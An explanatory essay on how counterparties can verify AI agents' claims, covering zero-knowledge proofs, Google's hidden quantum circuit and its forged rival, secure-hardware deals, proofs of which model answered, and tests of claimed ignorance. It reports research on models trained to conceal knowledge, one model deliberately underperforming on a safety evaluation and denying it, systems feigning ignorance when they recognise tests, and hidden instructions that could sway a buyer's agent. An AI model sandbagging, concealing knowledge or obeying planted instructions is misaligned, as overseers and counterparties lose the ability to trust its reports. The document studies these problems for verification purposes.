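1. The agent picks a random number that it will use only once, called a nonce. It picks 4 and sends 2⁴ mod 23 = 16.
2. The company sends a random challenge between 0 and 10, in this case 3.
3. The agent multiplies the challenge by the secret and adds the nonce. It gets 4 + 3 × 7 = 25, and sends 25 mod 11 = 3.
4. The company checks that 2³ equals 16 × 13³ mod 23. Both are 8, so it accepts.

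The check works because 2⁴ × (2⁷)³ equals 2 to the power of 4 + 3 × 7. If the challenge had been 5, the agent would have computed 4 + 5 × 7 = 39 and sent 6. The company would then have found that 2⁶ and 16 × 13⁵ both leave a remainder of 18.

Now suppose an extractor saves a copy of the agent just after it has sent 16, and gives one copy the challenge 3 and the other the challenge 5. It receives two equations with the same nonce:

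nonce + 3 × secret = 3 (mod 11)

nonce + 5 × secret = 6 (mod 11)

Subtracting one from the other gives 2 × secret = 3 (mod 11). The only solution between 0 and 10 is 7, because 2 × 7 = 14, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 11.

This is also why the protocol is sound. Anyone who could answer two different challenges after the same opening message could do this subtraction and find the secret. A prover that can't find the secret can therefore answer at most one of the 11 challenges, and passes with a probability of at most 1 in 11. With numbers this small, anyone could find the secret by trying every possibility. Real systems use numbers so large that trying them all is impractical and a prover that is bluffing almost never passes even one round.

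If the company picks its challenges at random, the exchange reveals nothing about the secret to the company or anyone listening, because someone who doesn't know the secret can produce the same record by working backwards. They pick the challenge 3 and the answer 3, and then find the opening message that fits. It is 16, because 16 × 13³ leaves 8, just as 2³ does. Proofs that reveal nothing about the secret in this way are called zero-knowledge proofs. Since anyone can write such a record, it doesn't convince people who weren't there.

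Unlike a person, a software agent can be restarted from a saved state. A counterparty able to do this could act as an extractor, which is normally a device in a mathematical argument. It would send the agent two different challenges for the same nonce and calculate the secret from the answers. To prevent this, an agent should leave the protocol to a separate program that never answers two challenges with one nonce.

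### What "know" means in such a proof

This sense of "know" is narrower than the everyday one. A phone that stores the number 7 can pass the test without understanding or believing anything, and a mathematician who understands the protocol but has forgotten the number will fail. The definition also doesn't specify what counts as part of the prover. An agent that forwards every challenge to a partner and returns the partner's answers will pass, even though only the partner holds the secret. The company learns that the agent, together with whatever it can consult, can use the secret.

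The proof also does not show how the agent obtained the secret. An employee may have leaked it, in which case there may be no flaw. Any number of agents could pass the same test, so passing it does not support an agent's claim that it has told nobody else.

The method requires a property that a computer can check. For example, a computer can check whether an input crashes a particular version of a program by running the program on it. General-purpose tools can now prove that a given program accepted a secret input without revealing the input. In principle, the agent could use one to prove that it has a crashing input without giving it away, so it could still sell it. Researchers had tried this on publicly known flaws before Google used it for an unpublished attack in 2026.

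### Google's hidden circuit

Elliptic-curve cryptography protects Bitcoin and Ethereum transactions, among much else. Its security depends on a problem like recovering the secret 7 from the public 13 in Schnorr's protocol, but with numbers far too large for any ordinary computer. A large enough quantum computer could solve it with Shor's algorithm. How soon that could happen depends partly on how many logical qubits (error-corrected units of quantum memory) and Toffoli gates (a resource-intensive basic operation) the attack needs.

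In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (March 2026), Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues announced two circuits, or sequences of quantum operations, for the attack. One needs at most 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, and the other at most 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million Toffoli gates. They did not publish the circuits. In *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (2026), Babbush and Neven explain that they wanted to let others verify the threat without giving attackers a roadmap.

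Google wrote a program that takes a secret circuit as its input and does the following:

1. It computes a hash of the circuit, which Google published as a commitment.
2. It uses the circuit's own data to generate 9,024 test inputs.
3. It simulates the circuit on each input and checks the result.
4. It counts the qubits and gates and checks that they stay within the stated limits.

A tool called a zero-knowledge virtual machine ran this program and produced a short proof that it had finished without an error.

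Generating the tests from the circuit replaces the random challenges of a live verifier. Google couldn't choose easy tests, because any change to the circuit would also change the tests. If a circuit gave wrong results on more than 1% of inputs, its chance of passing all 9,024 tests would be at most

0.99⁹⁰²⁴ ≈ 2⁻¹³⁰

This is so small that privately trying billions of faulty circuits would be useless. Smaller error rates do little harm, since a circuit that is wrong on 1% of inputs makes the attack fail at most 1% of the time.

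The proof covers only one step of the announced attack, the addition of two points on the curve, for which the smaller circuit uses at most 2.7 million gates. The full attack needs 28 such additions and some table lookups, which comes to about 81 million gates. Readers can check this calculation themselves because it uses standard published methods. The proof doesn't cover the estimate that the attack would take minutes, which rests on assumptions about future hardware.

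### A forged proof

About two weeks later, the security company Trail of Bits published a proof that it had a circuit requiring even fewer resources, with 1,164 qubits and no Toffoli gates, but no such circuit existed. *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* explains that the program being proved did not verify that its secret input was a legitimate circuit, so an illegitimate input could make it report resource counts that were too low. Google's original verifier accepted the forgery, and nobody could have told from the proof alone that it was false.

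Google patched the program, and Babbush and colleagues released a corrected version of their paper on April 15. Their scientific claims stood.

The cryptography correctly proved that the program had accepted some input, but the program also accepted inputs that were not valid circuits. A Lean proof has the same problem when its formal statement is weaker than the claim in words.

A skeptic should therefore not have used 2⁻¹³⁰ as the false-acceptance rate. If the skeptic had thought there was a 5% chance that the program contained an error a dishonest prover could exploit, the ratio in Bayes' rule would have been at most 1 ÷ 0.05, or 20, and the proof would have raised even odds to at most about 95%. Trail of Bits concludes that such proofs move trust rather than remove it. Readers have to rely on compilers, proof systems and the people who wrote the program instead of the judgment of quantum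 experts.

Trail of Bits could find the errors because Google had published its simulator and detailed instructions. A company that receives a proof of this kind should insist on seeing the program behind it or, better, write that program itself.

Babbush and colleagues also mention that the last stage of their proof relies on elliptic curves, so a large enough quantum computer could forge it.

### What the proof gave away

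Comparable circuits became public about two months after Google's announcement, in Schrottenloher's *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (2026). They need about 1.5% more qubits than Google's and between 6.5% and 10% fewer Toffoli gates. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which more than 100 people and their AI agents improved a circuit for the same step. By July 26, they had reduced the product of qubit count and gate count to less than half of Google's figure. Their circuit solves a slightly different version of the task, so the two figures are not strictly comparable.

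This doesn't mean the proof leaked the circuits. A zero-knowledge proof hides everything except the truth of its statement, but the statement itself can be informative. Babbush and colleagues list two facts that their statement revealed: the circuit performs classical, reversible arithmetic, and the attack adds points in batches using precomputed tables. Both were already common in published designs. The statement also gave rivals an exact resource target to aim for.

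Schrottenloher took the main idea from an earlier paper, which split a demanding calculation into two parts to save memory. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, Gidney (2026) writes that he and his Google colleagues knew their earlier papers contained what a rival would need. One of those papers, published four months before the proof, explained how to multiply numbers with fewer qubits.

Gidney, who helped write the Google paper, also argues that such proofs are bad at keeping research secret. Announcing a hidden solution attracts people to the problem, knowing that a solution exists makes it easier to find, and criminals learn from the announcement whom to threaten. He concludes that researchers should publish openly, whereas Babbush and Neven had urged other teams to follow Google's example. Nobody knows how long the rediscovery would have taken without the proof, so we can't tell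 how much the proof sped it up.

An agent selling a report of a software flaw may need secrecy for much less time, since two months could be enough for the company to buy the report and repair the program. But a public proof that a certain version contains a serious flaw would tell attackers where to look, so the agent should send the proof only to the company. The company could still pass it on, and a proof like Google's would convince anyone who read it.

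### Deals inside secure hardware

A proof about a hidden item can also leave a buyer with the wrong item. Stephenson and colleagues imagine someone who wants a forklift and receives proof that a hidden object can lift 10,000 pounds while using little gasoline, but the object is an elephant. Likewise, the company might pay for a proven crash and find that it affects only a test feature that no customer uses. The company could ask for proofs of other properties, but each one takes computation and reveals more about the flaw.

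Stephenson and colleagues propose letting the buyer's AI agent see everything, in a place from which it can't take anything away. Both sides' agents run inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. For the flaw report, an NDAI agreement would work like this:

1. The company gives its agent a budget, and the operator gives the flaw to its own agent.
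2. Inside the hardware, the operator's agent shows the flaw to the company's agent, which can test it on a copy of the program.
3. The company's agent offers a price or declines, and the operator's agent accepts or refuses.
4. If both accept, the hardware releases the flaw to the company and the payment to the operator together. If not, it deletes the session.

A human expert who had inspected the flaw could not forget it on request, but the hardware can erase an AI agent along with everything it has seen. If negotiations fail, the company then learns only that there was no deal. This resolves Arrow's paradox if the deletion is complete.

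Both sides have to trust the hardware's maker and anyone with physical access to the machine. Stephenson and colleagues assume in their main result that the hardware is fully secure, but acknowledge that attackers sometimes break into such systems. They suggest splitting the secret among several providers, so that *k* of them would have to collude to read it. If each provider's breach comes to light with probability *p* and costs the provider a penalty *C*, collusion doesn't pay as long as the secret is worth no more than

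k × C × [1 − (1 − p)ᵏ] ÷ (1 − p)ᵏ

With a 50% chance of detection and a penalty of $10,000, a single provider can safely hold a secret worth up to $10,000. If three providers would have to collude, the limit is $210,000. These figures assume that the providers' chances of detection are independent. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the chance of detection.

Each side must also trust its own agent's judgment. The company's agent may overpay, but never by more than its budget allows, and the operator's agent can refuse an offer that is too low. In one of the paper's examples, the budget limit means the company's agent can make payment errors about 50% larger before the arrangement stops being worthwhile. These safeguards don't help if the company's agent misjudges the flaw itself, for instance because the operator's material contains hidden instructions to approve it.

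The deletion removes only the data inside the hardware. The operator still has its original copy of the flaw and could sell it to someone else the same day.

An agent also has to confirm that it is running inside such hardware before it reveals anything. In *Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026), the model that plays the seller gets its information about the arrangement from its prompt. Anyone can write such a prompt, including a buyer who wants the secret for free. The operator should therefore withhold the flaw until it has checked evidence from the hardware itself about where its agent is running.

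## Proving which model produced an answer

The software company needs to know which model wrote the message it received. A track record or an audit describes one model, but the company sees only text from the operator's server. The operator could build a good record with an expensive model and then use a cheaper one to write the next report.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) audited 24 endpoints, each a single model offered by a service that resells access to well-known models. Some endpoints failed tests of whether they were running the advertised model, and a higher price did not mean a more faithful service.

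A model's behavior can also change without anyone intending to deceive. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) mentions a bug at Anthropic that for weeks kept the most likely tokens from being chosen, so some replies to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters. Evidence about which model is running should therefore also cover its settings and the software around it.

### A model's statement of its own name

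The easiest check is to ask the model what it is, but its answer can be wrong. In *Some models don't identify with their official name*, a survey of 102 models, 36 named a different language model at least once. Kimi K2.5 answered "hi" by introducing itself as Anthropic's Claude. When asked in Chinese, Claude Sonnet 4.6 called itself ChatGPT in reply to one prompt and DeepSeek in reply to another.

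*STEMMA* (2026) found that models that misidentified their developer mostly named companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. An operator passing off a cheap model as a better-known one is likely to advertise the same companies, so the model's mistake may support the operator's lie.

Reasoning models are better at identifying themselves. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), four of them named the right model family in 314 of 320 trials, but none gave its exact model name. The family name is not enough to link an answer to a track record, because a track record belongs to an exact version. An operator can also instruct the model to give a particular name.

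### Comparing outputs with a reference model

A tester who has a trusted copy of the advertised model can compare its outputs with the provider's. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) collects one response per prompt from the provider and typically 100 from the trusted copy, then ranks the provider's response among them by the probability the copy assigns to its tokens. If the provider is running the same model, every rank is equally likely. If the provider's responses consistently rank near one end, the provider is probably running something else.

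The test should flag a different model but not a harmless change of settings. The method in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) flagged 78% of swapped models and 8% of small changes in temperature. If the company had put the probability of a swap at 5%, and the only alternative was a small change in temperature, a flag would raise that probability to about 34%.

A provider can make detection harder by swapping the model on only some requests. *API-TAIL* (2026) looks for this pattern. Legitimate differences in settings tend to shift all of a provider's responses, while partial substitution adds a few that remain unusual for the advertised model. But all these tests rely on many responses from a service, so a provider that swaps the model only when generating a single important report will probably pass.

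### Replaying an answer with the same random numbers

DiFR, which Karvonen and colleagues published in November 2025, checks a particular answer. A model's software picks each token using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. If the provider and the verifier run the same model with the same seed, they should get nearly the same tokens.

They will not always match exactly, because computers round numbers and the order of additions affects the rounding. In one experiment that Karvonen and colleagues cite, 1,000 runs of the same input produced 80 different outputs, although the software always picked the most likely token. DiFR therefore measures how large each disagreement is:

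1. The verifier feeds the finished answer through its own trusted copy of the model, which gives every possible next token a score at each position.
2. It uses the seed to recreate the random noise, multiplies the noise by the temperature and adds it to the scores. The token with the highest total is the one the provider should have picked.
3. It subtracts the total of the token the provider did pick, and averages these gaps over many tokens.
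4. It flags the answer if the average is larger than honest hardware differences would explain.

If the best token's total is 5.20 and the provider's token has 5.19, rounding could easily have reversed their order, but rounding is an unlikely explanation if the provider's token has 3.70.

More than 98% of tokens matched exactly in the tests. With 300 tokens, the method almost perfectly detected a model with weights compressed to 4 bits each (AUROC above 0.999). Small changes were harder to detect when the provider and the verifier used different types of chip.

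The company can run this check itself if the agent uses an open-weight model. For a closed model, it needs the developer or an auditor with a copy of the model to run the check. The company should also choose the seed, since an operator that chooses the seed can try many and send the answer it likes best.

Karvonen and colleagues also tested compact fingerprints of a model's activations, which revealed the same compression after only two tokens. But a matching fingerprint doesn't prove that the model wrote the text, because a person could write the flaw report, run the advertised model on it and send the genuine fingerprint.

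### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

A provider that wants to keep its weights secret can publish a cryptographic commitment to them and attach a zero-knowledge proof to each answer. The proof shows that the committed model produces that answer from the given input, and the verifier can check it without a copy of the model.

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes a process in which the prover first rewrites the model's calculations in whole-number arithmetic. Most of these calculations are matrix multiplications, which consist of very long sums. A method called sumcheck lets a verifier check such a sum without adding it up.

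Suppose the prover claims that 3, 5, 2 and 7 add up to 17. It adds each half, getting 8 and 9, and sends the verifier the line 8 + x, which equals 8 at x = 0 and 9 at x = 1. The verifier checks that 8 + 9 = 17 and picks a random point, such as x = 10, where the line equals 18. The prover and verifier then draw lines through the matching numbers in each half. The line from 3 to 2 is 3 − x, which equals −7 at x = 10, and the line from 5 to 7 is 5 + 2x, which equals 25. The prover now only has to show that −7 and 25 add up to 18, a sum half as long.

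A prover that claimed a total of 20 would have to send a different line, such as 9 + 2x, whose value at 10 is 29. Two different lines meet at one point at most, so the prover almost certainly still has a false claim to defend. After 24 such rounds, a sum of nearly 17 million terms shrinks to a single value, which the verifier checks against the commitments. (Products of two matrices require curves instead of lines, but the reasoning is the same.)

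The table compares two research systems, zkLLM and DeepProve, with a prover from the company Attestable. It also includes a spot check that takes less computation, from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026), which reports a rerun of zkLLM for comparison. The hardware and inputs vary, so only large differences mean much.

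| Method | Model | Time to prove | Time to verify | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | 388 s | 2.4 s | 183 kB |
| DeepProve, 1,024-token prompt | Gemma 3 270M | 1,278 s | 5.1 s | 18 MB |
| Attestable | Gemma 4 31B | 0.019 s per token | not reported | 4.4–7.9 MiB |
| Spot check | Llama-2-7B | 5.8 ms to commit | 12 ms | 3.4 MB |

At Attestable's reported speed, a 500-token flaw report would take about ten seconds to prove. Proving time also depends heavily on the setup. For zkLLM with a 2,048-token prompt, Xia and colleagues measured 47.8 seconds for one of Llama-2-7B's 32 layers, which works out to about 25 minutes for the whole model.

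Their study, from November 2026, found that no single step takes up most of the proving time in every system. When they proved a fine-tuning step for a 7-billion-weight model, opening the commitments to the fixed weights took about 11.5 seconds at every input length. Opening the commitments to intermediate values took 6.2 seconds for a 64-token input and 54.6 seconds for a 2,048-token input. Long inputs, such as a large program file, are therefore likely to make proofs much slower.

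### What a valid proof leaves open

The model in the proof usually differs slightly from the one customers use. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (Yoon, Zhang and Liao, 2026) explains that provers work with a version rounded to whole numbers, because proving the original arithmetic could take more than 1,200 times as long. The rounding can be nearly harmless or noticeably degrade the model, depending on which calculations it affects, so an auditor should test the rounded version.

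A commitment also doesn't show that the committed model is good. Xia and colleagues describe an attack in which a provider keeps the advertised number of weights but chooses them so that the calculation reduces to that of a much smaller model. The proof is still valid, so the company has to check that the commitment belongs to a model that somebody has tested.

The proving software can also have errors. In the version of zkLLM that Xia and colleagues modified, someone could change the model's weights and the proof would still pass, because the code did not tie the weights' values to the claim. Software with this error can't establish which model ran, even if the mathematics is sound.

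### Checking one random path

Anchuri and colleagues save time by checking only a small part of the calculation. The provider commits to all the activations from one run. The verifier then picks a random path through the network, from an output back to the input, and the provider reveals the activations and weights needed to recompute each unit on that path. The verifier accepts if every unit's value follows from the values that feed into it.

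This works well against a provider that runs another model and commits to that model's activations. In the experiments, even Llama-2-7B and its chat version, whose weights are very similar, differed measurably along the tested paths. Attempts to forge activations for Llama-2-7B also failed on all of the roughly 3.5 million paths.

The guarantee is much weaker when a provider tampers with the calculation in only one place. If it alters a single unit in a layer of 4,096, a random path has at most a 1 in 4,096 chance of passing through that unit. The verifier would need more than 12,000 independent paths to catch the change with 95% probability. Anchuri and colleagues leave security against arbitrary cheating on language models as an open problem. Their check also reveals some of the weights, so it is not zero-knowledge.

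A low detection rate can still deter a provider from swapping models if it answers many requests and faces a large penalty when caught. If each check has a 1% chance of exposing a swap, a provider that cheats on 300 checked requests has about a 95% chance of being caught. The same check offers little protection against a provider that cheats only once, to tell an unusually valuable lie.

### Secure hardware

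A trusted execution environment, the sealed part of a processor in which two agents could negotiate, can also sign an attestation of what it ran. The chip computes a hash of the software it loads, and that software can hash the model, the input and the answer. The chip signs these hashes with a key its manufacturer vouches for. The company checks the signature and compares the model's hash with the one an auditor published.

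This is much faster than a zero-knowledge proof, but the company has to trust the hardware and the software inside it, as it would in such a negotiation. Known physical attacks on these chips are a particular concern because the operator may keep the machine in its own building.

### Proofs of training

An operator may also want to prove how it made the model. *VeriLoRA* (2025) proves that a fine-tuning step followed the declared procedure. The proof takes 122 to 249 seconds for models with 3 to 13 billion weights. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) combines the proofs of 10,000 steps into one certificate in about nine minutes, but each step takes at least 17 seconds to prove, so proving them one after another would take at least 47 hours. Such a proof can show that the operator used certain data for fine-tuning, but not what the original model had already learned.

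*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) certifies how the finished model performs instead of proving the training steps. The auditor chooses a scoring rule, and the developer commits to the weights. The auditor reveals the test texts only after that, so the developer can't adjust the model to suit them. The developer then proves what score the committed weights achieve, without revealing the weights.

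Liang and colleagues estimate that proving the main calculations for a 512-token test takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. They got these estimates by adding up measurements of separate operations, so a complete proof may take longer. The auditor needs less than half a second to verify the result.

Despite its name, this proof of training does not show how the developer trained the model or on what data. It also doesn't cover behavior that the test texts don't bring out. A developer could train a model to hide flaws in one company's products, and the model would pass every test that doesn't involve them.

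### A genuine answer can still be false

Proving that model M produced answer A does not prove that A is true or honest. If M misread the file, or the operator instructed it to report a serious flaw with 90% confidence, a perfect proof still confirms only that M wrote the report. The company should therefore insist on seeing the full input, including the operator's instructions.

Knowing which model wrote the report lets the company apply what it already knows about that model. Suppose 70% of M's reports are right, but only 30% of those from a cheaper model, and the company sees a 40% chance of a swap. It should give the report a probability of

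0.6 × 0.70 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.54

Proof that M wrote it raises this to 70%, which is as far as evidence about the model's identity can go.

### A combined certificate

The company can learn more about this particular report if the proof also covers a correctness probe, which estimates from a model's activations how likely an answer is to be right. Suppose the agent's message comes with a score of 0.83. The company could obtain a certificate for that score as follows:

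1. The operator commits to the model's weights. An auditor then builds a probe for that model, tests it on flaw reports with known outcomes, and publishes the results with a commitment to the probe.
2. The company supplies its program file and a random seed. The operator runs the committed model once and discloses the full input.
3. The operator proves that the model produced this report from this input and seed.
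4. It also proves that the committed probe, applied to the activations from the same run, gives 0.83.

Proving the probe's score adds little work, since the score involves only one weighted sum and one further function. Showing that the activations come from the right run is harder. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) proves each layer separately and links the proofs by commitments to the activations between layers. The probe's proof could use one of these commitments.

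I know of no published system that does all of this for a large model.

Even with such a certificate, the company would have to assume that:

- the cryptography is secure, and the proving software has no exploitable errors;
- the auditor is honest, labeled the test reports correctly, and tested the rounded version of the model that appears in the proof;
- the probe works as well on this file and these instructions as it did in the audit;
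- the operator did not try many inputs or runs and submit only the one with the highest score;
- the operator did not use its knowledge of the probe to find instructions that raise the score without making the report more reliable;
- real flaws are as common among the reports the company receives as they were in the audit.

The auditor can't easily remove the risk of a manipulated score by keeping the probe secret, because the operator needs the probe to produce the proof. Running the probe inside secure hardware would hide it, but the company would then also have to trust the hardware.

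The assumption about how common real flaws are can matter more than the cryptography. If half the reports in the audit were real, a calibrated score of 0.83 multiplies the odds that a report is real by 0.83 ÷ 0.17, or about 4.9. If only one in twenty of the reports the company receives is real, the same score raises the probability from 5% to just 20%. An input that crashes the program would settle whether there is a flaw with far less work, so the combined certificate is mainly useful for judgments such a test can't settle, such as how serious the flaw is.

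## Claims of ignorance

A proof of knowledge convinces a skeptic because nobody without the secret can complete it. There is no equivalent proof of ignorance, because a system that holds a secret can do almost anything that a system without it can do. Suppose the software company designs a test that every agent ignorant of a certain flaw will pass. An agent that knows the flaw can work out how an ignorant one would answer, give the same answers, and pass just as often. The likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is then 1, so the company learns nothing from a pass.

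Feigning ignorance takes some skill. On a test of 40 four-choice questions, an ignorant agent should get about ten right by luck. A clumsy liar that avoids every right answer gets none, which an ignorant agent would do only about once in 100,000 tests (0.75⁴⁰). A better liar picks at random, so its score looks like an ignorant agent's.

### What a listener can infer from silence

A listener who knows what the speaker wants can still learn something from a claim to have no information. Suppose the company asks each operator for its agent's record, meaning the share of past reports that were right, and pays more the higher it expects that share to be. These shares are spread evenly from 0 to 1. An operator can prove its record or claim to have none, but can't fake one.

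If the company knows that every operator has a record, hiding it doesn't work. If all of them stayed silent, the company would expect each record to be average, 0.5, so every operator above 0.5 would do better to show its record. The company would then expect 0.25 from the rest, so operators above 0.25 would show theirs too. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) describes how this continues until every record is disclosed. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published this result, called unraveling, in 1981.

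Unraveling can stop early if the company only decides whether to buy and would buy from an average operator, because then no operator needs to show anything. It can also stop early if proof is expensive. If proving a record costs as much as a 0.05 increase in quality is worth, operators with quality below 0.10 stay silent. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) extends this case to information that goes out of date.

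The exception that matters most for AI systems is Ronald Dye's, from 1985. Some speakers really have no information, and they can't prove it. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) identifies this as a common reason for unraveling to fail. Let *p* be the share of operators that have a record, and suppose that those below a cutoff *x* claim to have none. The company can't distinguish them from newcomers, whose average quality is 0.5, so from a silent operator it expects

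[(1 − p) × 0.5 + p·x × x/2] ÷ [(1 − p) + p·x]

An operator exactly at the cutoff does equally well either way, so this must equal *x*. The solution is

x = √(1 − p) ÷ (1 + √(1 − p))

| Operators with a record | Cutoff for staying silent | Silent operators that are hiding a record |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.41 | 29% |
| 90% | 0.24 | 68% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 90% |

An operator's claim to have no record becomes less believable as more operators have one, and this hurts honest newcomers. When 90% of operators have a record, the company treats a newcomer of average quality as if its quality were 0.24.

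The theoretical model assumes a speaker that knows what it knows and wants to look good. But a language model may say "I don't know" because training made it cautious, and sometimes its operator wants it to look ignorant. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether such a claim is informative.

### "I do not know"

*LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 2,226 dated facts about the US economy, such as the inflation rate in June 2023. In one prompt, the model had to pick the right value from three or four candidates. In another, each candidate appeared twice, once with a claim to know it and once with an admission of guessing. The measure of knowledge excluded numbers that a model could get right by repeating the previous month's value.

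GPT-5 claimed to know 38% of the facts but picked the right value 76% of the time. Even among facts it said it did not know, it was right 61% of the time, when guessing would give about 27%. A model that recognized nearly half of those values and guessed the rest would get about the same score. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B did little better than chance on the facts they said they did not know (34% and 29%). Two small Qwen models overstated their knowledge, claiming to know about 70% of the facts and getting 36% to 37% right. GPT-5 dates from 2025, so newer models may behave differently.

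GPT-5 said it did not know Intel's share price at the end of January 2021, then chose the correct answer, $55.51, from four options. It was not necessarily lying, because it may have stored enough information to recognize the price but not enough to recall it with any confidence. A counterparty that wants to know whether a model stores something should therefore make it choose an answer even after it has said "I don't know".

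Other models deny knowledge because someone trained them to. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a fact while denying that they knew it. One gave advice suited to a woman but said it had no information about the user's gender. Another followed instructions written in a simple code, and a third hinted at a secret word. The researchers then gave a weaker model, the auditor, tools for finding the secrets.

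The best method was to write the start of the model's answer, such as "My secret is:", and let the model continue. In a variant, the model wrote the user's next message. With these methods, the auditor found the coded instruction and the user's gender more than 90% of the time, though guessing would get the gender right half the time. Every method largely failed to find the secret word, although the models knew it. Asking for the word in another language helped. A counterparty that relied on the standard methods would have mistaken the models' denial for ignorance.

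*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) studies concealment that the researchers did not create themselves. Qwen3 models often state falsehoods about topics censored in China, such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, but occasionally answer correctly. The models revealed more of the truth when they continued plain text outside the usual chat format, were shown examples of truthful answers, or were fine-tuned on unrelated examples of honesty. None of these techniques eliminated the false answers.

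A failed search should reassure the company more if the method usually works. Say the company starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a model is hiding something. If the method exposes hidden knowledge nine times in ten, finding nothing lowers that probability to about 9%. If it works one time in ten, the probability falls only to 47%. The results for the secret word show that the same method can have a high or low success rate, depending on how the developer trained the model.

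### "My knowledge ends at this date"

A model's knowledge cutoff is the date its training data ends. If a flaw first appeared on a forum in March and the model's cutoff is in January, the model did not learn of that post in training. People who test models as forecasters also depend on cutoffs, because a model that already knows last year's share prices can appear to predict them.

*LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) measured cutoffs with 1,713 questions about news from 2021 to 2025, such as who was shot outside a New York hotel on December 4, 2024. It looked for dates when the quality of a model's answers dropped suddenly. The table gives both dates for models with two drops.

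| Model | Developer's date | Model's own answer | Measured on news |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | February 2023, September 2023 |

The measured date also depends on the subject. On the financial facts that Qian and colleagues used, Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy fell to chance for facts dated after mid-2021, more than two years before the last drop in its knowledge of the news. It still claimed to know financial facts dated as late as early 2023.

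A drop shows where knowledge becomes thin, which may be well before it ends. Anthropic gives two dates for one of its models, February 2025 for reliable knowledge and July 2025 for all training data. *FinCutBench* (2026) found that the measured boundaries of Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5.5 match the months Anthropic gives for reliable knowledge. Someone who needs the model to be ignorant should use the later date, since the model may know some things from the months in between. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) also warns that a model's knowledge may extend a few months past its developer's stated date.

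Telling a model to ignore what it knows does not stop it from using that knowledge. When Qian and colleagues instructed GPT-5 to answer as if on a given date in the past, the share of answers in which it claimed to already know the outcome fell from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy barely changed, from 76% to 75%. GPT-5 was still using remembered facts but presenting them as predictions.

### "I was not trained on this"

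A model's training cutoff does not show whether the model trained on a particular document because, as *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) points out, a cutoff is not a list of the training documents. Membership inference can at best show that a model did train on a text, not that it didn't.

Repeated negative tests do limit how often a model reveals knowledge of a subject. If it would do so on a share *r* of all possible questions, the chance of no hits in *n* random questions is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence:

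r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a model recognizes nothing in 300 trials, its recognition rate is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. Smaller tests rule out much less. *IdeaScientist* (2026) asked each of five models about ten papers published after a chosen date, and no model recognized any of them. At the same confidence level, each model could still recognize up to 26% of such papers. *IdeaScientist* therefore does not treat the result as proof that the models had never encountered the ten papers.

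The bound also assumes that the system behaves the same whether or not someone is testing it. Suppose it recognizes a share *t* of the tests and plays ignorant in those. The 300 misses then show only that r × (1 − t) is below 1%. If the system recognizes nine tests in ten, its true rate could be as high as 10%, and if it recognizes all of them, there is no bound. This concern is practical, since Cywiński and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI's o3 deliberately did badly on a fictional safety evaluation and then denied it.

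### "I have forgotten this"

Developers sometimes have to remove information from a trained model, for instance because a person has a legal right to have their data deleted. They could train a new model without the data, but that is too expensive for large models, so researchers have developed cheaper methods, called unlearning, that adjust the existing weights.

Information that a model seems to have forgotten can come back. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) lists several ways this can happen, including a short round of fine-tuning. Compression, which many operators use to save memory, can also restore the information. In *DurableUn*, Khan and Sohel (2026) tested seven unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B and found that storing each weight in 4 bits brought back content even in models that had passed an audit at full precision. Storing each weight in 8 bits did not. Unlearning often changes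 the weights only slightly, and rounding can erase those changes. If unlearning lowers a weight from 0.52 to 0.48 and compression rounds to the nearest tenth, both values become 0.5.

A stricter audit examines the unlearning method instead of one model's answers. Some methods come with a guarantee stated as a number, ε. It means that no observation of the model is more than e^ε times as likely, or less than 1/e^ε times as likely, as it would be without the deleted data. At ε = 0.1, the factor is about 1.1. Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, test such claims as follows:

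1. The auditor picks some batches of data at random and includes them in the training set.
2. It trains a model, then uses the method to unlearn those batches.
3. It examines the resulting model and guesses which batches had been in the training set.
4. After many runs, it converts its success rate into a lower limit on ε.

The lower limits were very small for two methods with mathematical guarantees but often exceeded 50 for methods without them, and e⁵⁰ is about 5 × 10²¹. These tests used a set of small images and the works of Shakespeare, so they don't show how the methods perform on frontier models. The audit can only refute a claim, because a small lower limit may mean either that the method works or that the auditor guessed badly.

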